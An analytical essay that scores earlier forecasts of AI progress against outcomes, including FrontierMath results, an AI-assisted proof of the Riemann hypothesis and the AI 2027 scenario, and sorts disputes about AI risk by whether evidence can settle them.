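Judging who was right requires outcomes, since repeated surveys show only who changed their mind. Some of the 2022 tournament's questions can now be scored, and actual results have already passed several of LEAP's forecasts for 2030. AI improved faster than most people in every group expected, but this has done little to settle the dispute about AI's dangers.

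### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of these were about AI's performance on tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the results AI achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

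| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups thought each result unlikely, but superforecasters were further off every time. The ratios are likelihood ratios for judging which group understands AI progress better. The four results are not independent, because rapid general improvement in language models raised all four scores. Multiplying the ratios, which would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, therefore overstates the evidence. The results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and a single ratio between two and four should shift trust toward the experts only modestly.

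The experts' optimism about technology made their forecasts less accurate on other questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tons that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

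Averaging forecasts improved accuracy more than expertise did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individuals also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This supports trend extrapolation only weakly, because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen.

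The tournament's organizers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. In their September 2025 follow-up, the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the better forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the worse ones.

This doesn't prove that skill and beliefs about risk are unrelated, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose that the true correlation is 0.3, and that skill accounts for 40% of the variation in people's scores and luck for the rest. The expected correlation in the data is then

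0.3 × √0.4 ≈ 0.19

and a study of 169 people would miss a correlation of that size about 30% of the time. The 38 questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy, and someone can be good at forecasting those without understanding AI. But the result does remove one shortcut. Nobody can currently settle the dispute about danger by pointing to the forecasting record of one side.

LEAP's data give a similar reason for caution. Murphy and colleagues had accuracy scores from earlier studies for some of the public panelists, and compared these scores with the same people's forecasts about AI. No correlation was larger than 0.27, so past accuracy explained at most about 7% of the variation in any forecast. On the question about the Millennium Prize Problems, people with better records tended to expect slower progress, and relying on their forecasts would have made a reader slightly less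 accurate.

### LEAP's early questions

Most of LEAP's questions have not formally resolved, but we already know enough to judge the forecasts for some. The table combines LEAP's figures with outcomes that Todd collected.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 75% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software tasks AI completes with 80% reliability | About 3 hours at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
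| Share of work tasks that AI assists | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

All four errors were in the same direction, as was the error on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on its hard problems to be 33% in 2030, and a model reached that soon after the survey closed. But the top quarter of superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030, so a group's median forecast is a poor guide to what its most optimistic members expect.

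The Forecasting Research Institute will resolve its FrontierMath question using the highest score that Epoch AI, the benchmark's developer, reports on the three original tiers of problems by January 1, 2031. A harder fourth tier doesn't count. If Epoch AI changes the original problems, the institute will commission a test on the old ones, and it may adjust a score if a model has trained on the answers. Later, lower scores can't change the result. Unless the institute makes such an adjustment, the median expert forecast will be at least 19 points too low, and the public's median forecast of 50% will be at least 44 points too low.

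The errors in timing were even larger, since AI passed the median expert's forecast more than four years early. The 23% of experts who expected a score of at least 90% by the end of 2030 were right about the level, but many of them probably also expected it to come later than it did.

This outcome also settles the argument over where AI was on the S-curve in 2025. Forecasters who thought the steepest progress was already over were wrong, but the trends that high forecasters cited were also too slow. A gain of five points every two months, starting from 19% in April 2025, would have produced a score of about 62% in September 2026, well below the actual 94%. The score rose from 19% to 40% by the end of 2025, which multiplied the odds of solving a problem by 2.8. On an S-curve, the odds would have multiplied by 2.8 again over the next eight or nine months, which gives only 65%, so progress sped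 up even relative to an S-curve.

Todd explains how he made a related mistake. He had not fully appreciated that, for much of a benchmark's range, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. He also placed his forecasts about halfway between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster one since, in case progress returned to its old pace. That is a sensible way to handle two conflicting trends, but it led him to forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026.

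Short-range forecasts have sometimes been much more accurate. In a survey scored in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against a result of 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and about 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests computer use. They were slightly too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. So people don't always underestimate AI, at least over a single year. LEAP's errors were larger partly because its horizon was longer and partly because progress accelerated in 2026.

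### The Riemann hypothesis and the resolution rule

In August and September 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, and a 20% chance by the end of 2030. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

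The proof is correct. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, instead of writing a conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers certified it within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the vetted statement exactly, and several checkers, some written by third parties in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

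LEAP's question is harder to resolve than the mathematics was to verify. Its rule has two parts:

- The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, must credibly report that AI has found a solution, or that people who testify to substantial AI assistance have.
- For a solution by people with AI's help, most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians must agree that the AI-assisted part is original, important and unlikely to have existed without the AI.

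Without a credible report from the Clay institute, the question resolves to "No".

The Clay Mathematics Institute responded on December 4 in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It considers the proof historic but is withholding the $1 million, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). A computer check alone doesn't satisfy the prize rules, which also require mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it. LEAP's rule requires a report of a solution, not a prize, so the Forecasting Research Institute could either count a statement like Clay's or wait for mathematicians to judge the proof.

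Several forecasters who gave low probabilities had anticipated this problem. According to LEAP, they pointed out that at least two years must pass between a solution's publication and the prize, which they thought made a "yes" by 2027 almost impossible whatever AI could do. If the rule did require a prize, their forecasts could prove right even if AI exceeded their expectations. Someone who gave 2% because of the two-year wait would get the same score as someone who gave 2% because they thought AI incapable of original mathematics.

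The second part of the rule is probably easier to meet. Alpöge directed the work, starting with an easier version of the problem, and says Claude supplied a key idea near the end (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). The panel would have to judge whether he would have had that idea anyway. A "yes" would be simpler to justify with the Navier–Stokes problem, because an OpenAI model solved it in September. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University have since found a stronger solution (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

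Whatever the formal result, AI has now done what the question was meant to detect. A quarter of LEAP's experts had given this at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter 10% or less. The outcome favors a forecaster who said 50% over one who said 10% by a likelihood ratio of five. AI researchers in general were further off than LEAP's panel. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, in which the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

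### Who came closest

Todd ranks the groups by how well they forecast AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, though reading their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have been fairly accurate.

This ranking is less rigorous than the tournament's scores. Company leaders rarely state probabilities or say how their forecasts should be judged, so Todd had to decide what they had predicted. The deadlines for their boldest claims, about AI that surpasses almost everyone at almost everything, have not passed. Todd also relied heavily on benchmarks and revenue. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, so a ranking based on economic statistics would be more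 favorable to the skeptics.

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, did well for such an aggressive forecast. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But on most quantities, progress was slower than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75% in July. The estimate depends as much on the method as on those five months of data. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would already have given 75%, and taking the median would have given 84%.

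At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. That estimate does not yet allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. Critics can fairly say that the forecast was too fast, while its defenders can fairly reply that most others were much too slow.

### Sorting the cruxes

Some disputes have ended, some should end by about 2030, and others must wait for the event people are arguing about. The rest concern definitions or values, which no measurement can settle. People stated some of the conclusions in the table in advance, and the others are inferences from their arguments.

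| Status | Crux | Measurement | Those who expect more change or danger conclude | Those who expect less conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | Would AI's progress in mathematics stall before 2030? | FrontierMath score | AI's trends are holding or speeding up | Problems with checkable answers are a special case |
| Settled | Can AI help solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics? | Computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis | AI can contribute important new ideas | Machines have added one more skill |
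| Largely settled | Can AI forecast as well as superforecasters? | ForecastBench scores | AI has matched another kind of expert judgment | The test omits much of a forecaster's work |
| Due by about 2030 | Will benchmark trends continue? | Length of tasks AI completes, in tests and at real companies | If growth continues, any ceiling is far away | If real work lags further behind, the tests mislead |
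| Due by about 2030 | Will automated AI research cause an intelligence explosion? | Speed of software progress for a given supply of chips | A several-fold speed-up shows that the feedback loop works | An unchanged speed shows that experiments are the bottleneck |
| Due by about 2030 | Will evaluators find capabilities that make AI hard to control? | Report by METR or a similar group | Five of 11 concerned participants would add 5 to 20 points to their risk estimates | The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% |
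| Settled only by the event | How fast will the economy grow after AI can do most work? | GDP growth once such AI exists | Growth near 18% a year means few tasks hold output back | Growth near 3.5% means adoption is slow or some tasks still need people |
| Settled only by the event | Can people control AI more capable than themselves? | Behavior of such AI when it could resist | Safe years don't guarantee permanent control | Safe years show that gradual safeguards work |
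| Definition | Is AI really intelligent, or "general"? | None that both sides accept | Performance is what counts | A mind needs more than performance |
| Value | How much risk is acceptable? | None | Even a small chance of extinction justifies slowing down | Present harms should take priority |

Benchmark trends are the easiest of these to measure, but FrontierMath is now nearly useless because models have almost reached the maximum score. Future tests will need tasks that are longer and harder to check. The two sides could agree now on which tasks matter, before they know how AI will do on them.

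For automated AI research, the hard part is finding a measurement that bears on the dispute. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated how much AI speeds up their coding. Their estimates rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The gain over working without AI therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, a factor of 12, which means it doubled about every two months. Correcting for an unusually strong model lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months.

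Employees probably overestimate the gain. If they always overstate it by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same, but a growing bias would make the gain seem to double faster than it does. Even a perfect measurement of coding speed wouldn't settle the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil. Both could accept that AI makes coding four times as fast and still disagree about whether research speeds up, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Tracking how quickly software improves, while allowing for the chips that companies add each year, would be more informative.

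The dispute about growth is also hard to settle because a conditional forecast can't be scored unless its condition comes true. Economists gave rapid AI progress by 2030 an average probability of 14%, so by their own estimate there is an 86% chance that their growth forecasts for that scenario can't be tested in 2030. If progress is slower, growth statistics won't help much, because both sides can explain why the economy looks normal while AI still has important limitations. For the same reason, the lack of a visible effect on GDP so far barely favors either side.

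LEAP's panel will vote at the end of 2030 on whether the condition came true. People could then compare actual growth with the two sides' forecasts, although economists who expect long delays in adoption would reasonably want several more years of data.

Evidence about control is lopsided. Suppose that one person thinks people have a 1% chance each year of losing control of highly capable AI, and another thinks the chance is 0.01%. After ten safe years, their hypotheses have assigned these probabilities to what happened:

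0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

0.9999¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%

The likelihood ratio is only 1.1, so a decade without disaster would hardly help to choose between them. It would count much more against someone who expected a 20% chance of disaster each year, because ten safe years would then have a probability of only 11%. Safe years can therefore discredit extreme forecasts of danger fairly soon, but may not discredit moderate ones within a lifetime. A loss of control would settle the question quickly, but perhaps too late for anyone to use the answer. Experiments on weaker models give earlier evidence, if both sides agree that those models resemble the ones they worry about.

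Even the forecast closest to the subject of transformative AI depends on definitions. The institute has said that it will never resolve LEAP's question about the scale of AI's impact by 2040, because the answer is inherently subjective. In a question due in 2030, the tournament instead asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The question will have a clear answer, but someone who rejects Bostrom's idea of AGI has no reason to accept his verdict.

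### Why a settled crux can leave a view unmoved

One innocent reason is that rival theories may predict the same result. Suppose that on one theory AI is becoming generally superhuman, and on another it excels only where a computer can check the answers. Mathematics is the most checkable subject, so both theories lead us to expect success there. If the first gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 2027 a 15% chance and the second gave it 10%, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. The proof therefore gives people little reason to switch theories, even though it astonished people who held either one. Williams asks whether the proof is a "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. To serve as that warning, such a proof would have to be unlikely unless dangerous AI were close.

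The participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had expected to learn little about the danger of AI if it succeeded in mathematics, so they can consistently keep their views now that it has. Someone who cited AI's inability to do original mathematics as a main reason for skepticism cannot consistently do the same.

People can also keep their conclusion by revising the claim that supported it, which isn't always an evasion. The dispute over ForecastBench, which compares AI with human forecasters, is an example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems have probably caught up with them. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, replied in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the test has only yes-or-no questions, while most of the company's client work calls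 for a full range of probabilities and written reasons. The benchmark also doesn't capture teamwork or the updating of forecasts as news arrives.

Those limitations are real, but Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in pointing them out. Its reply would be more persuasive if the company named a test of teamwork or updating and said what it would conclude if AI passed.

Arithmetic can help to tell a fair revision from an evasion. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 75% chance that original mathematics will remain beyond AI. If it does, the skeptic is 90% sure that AI won't transform the economy by 2040, and if it doesn't, 80% sure. The skeptic's overall confidence is

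0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 80% = 87.5%

When AI proves the Riemann hypothesis, the skeptic's confidence should fall from 87.5% to 80%. That is a small change, and the skeptic doesn't have to make a larger one. But suppose the skeptic then says that the real obstacle is AI's inability to choose worthwhile questions, and returns to 87.5%. The 80% already allowed for that obstacle, along with all the others. Without new evidence about AI's ability to choose questions, returning to 87.5% counts the same doubt twice.

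The same discipline applies to people who expect an intelligence explosion. Those who move the date from 2027 to 2029 because progress ran at 65% of the predicted pace are responding to evidence. But if they move it by another two years every two years and remain equally confident, they are never counting the delays as evidence against the theory. Both sides could guard against this by recording, before each new result, how confident they would be after every possible outcome. In its next survey, LEAP could name a few results due within a year and ask panelists to forecast AI's impact in 2040 under each of them.
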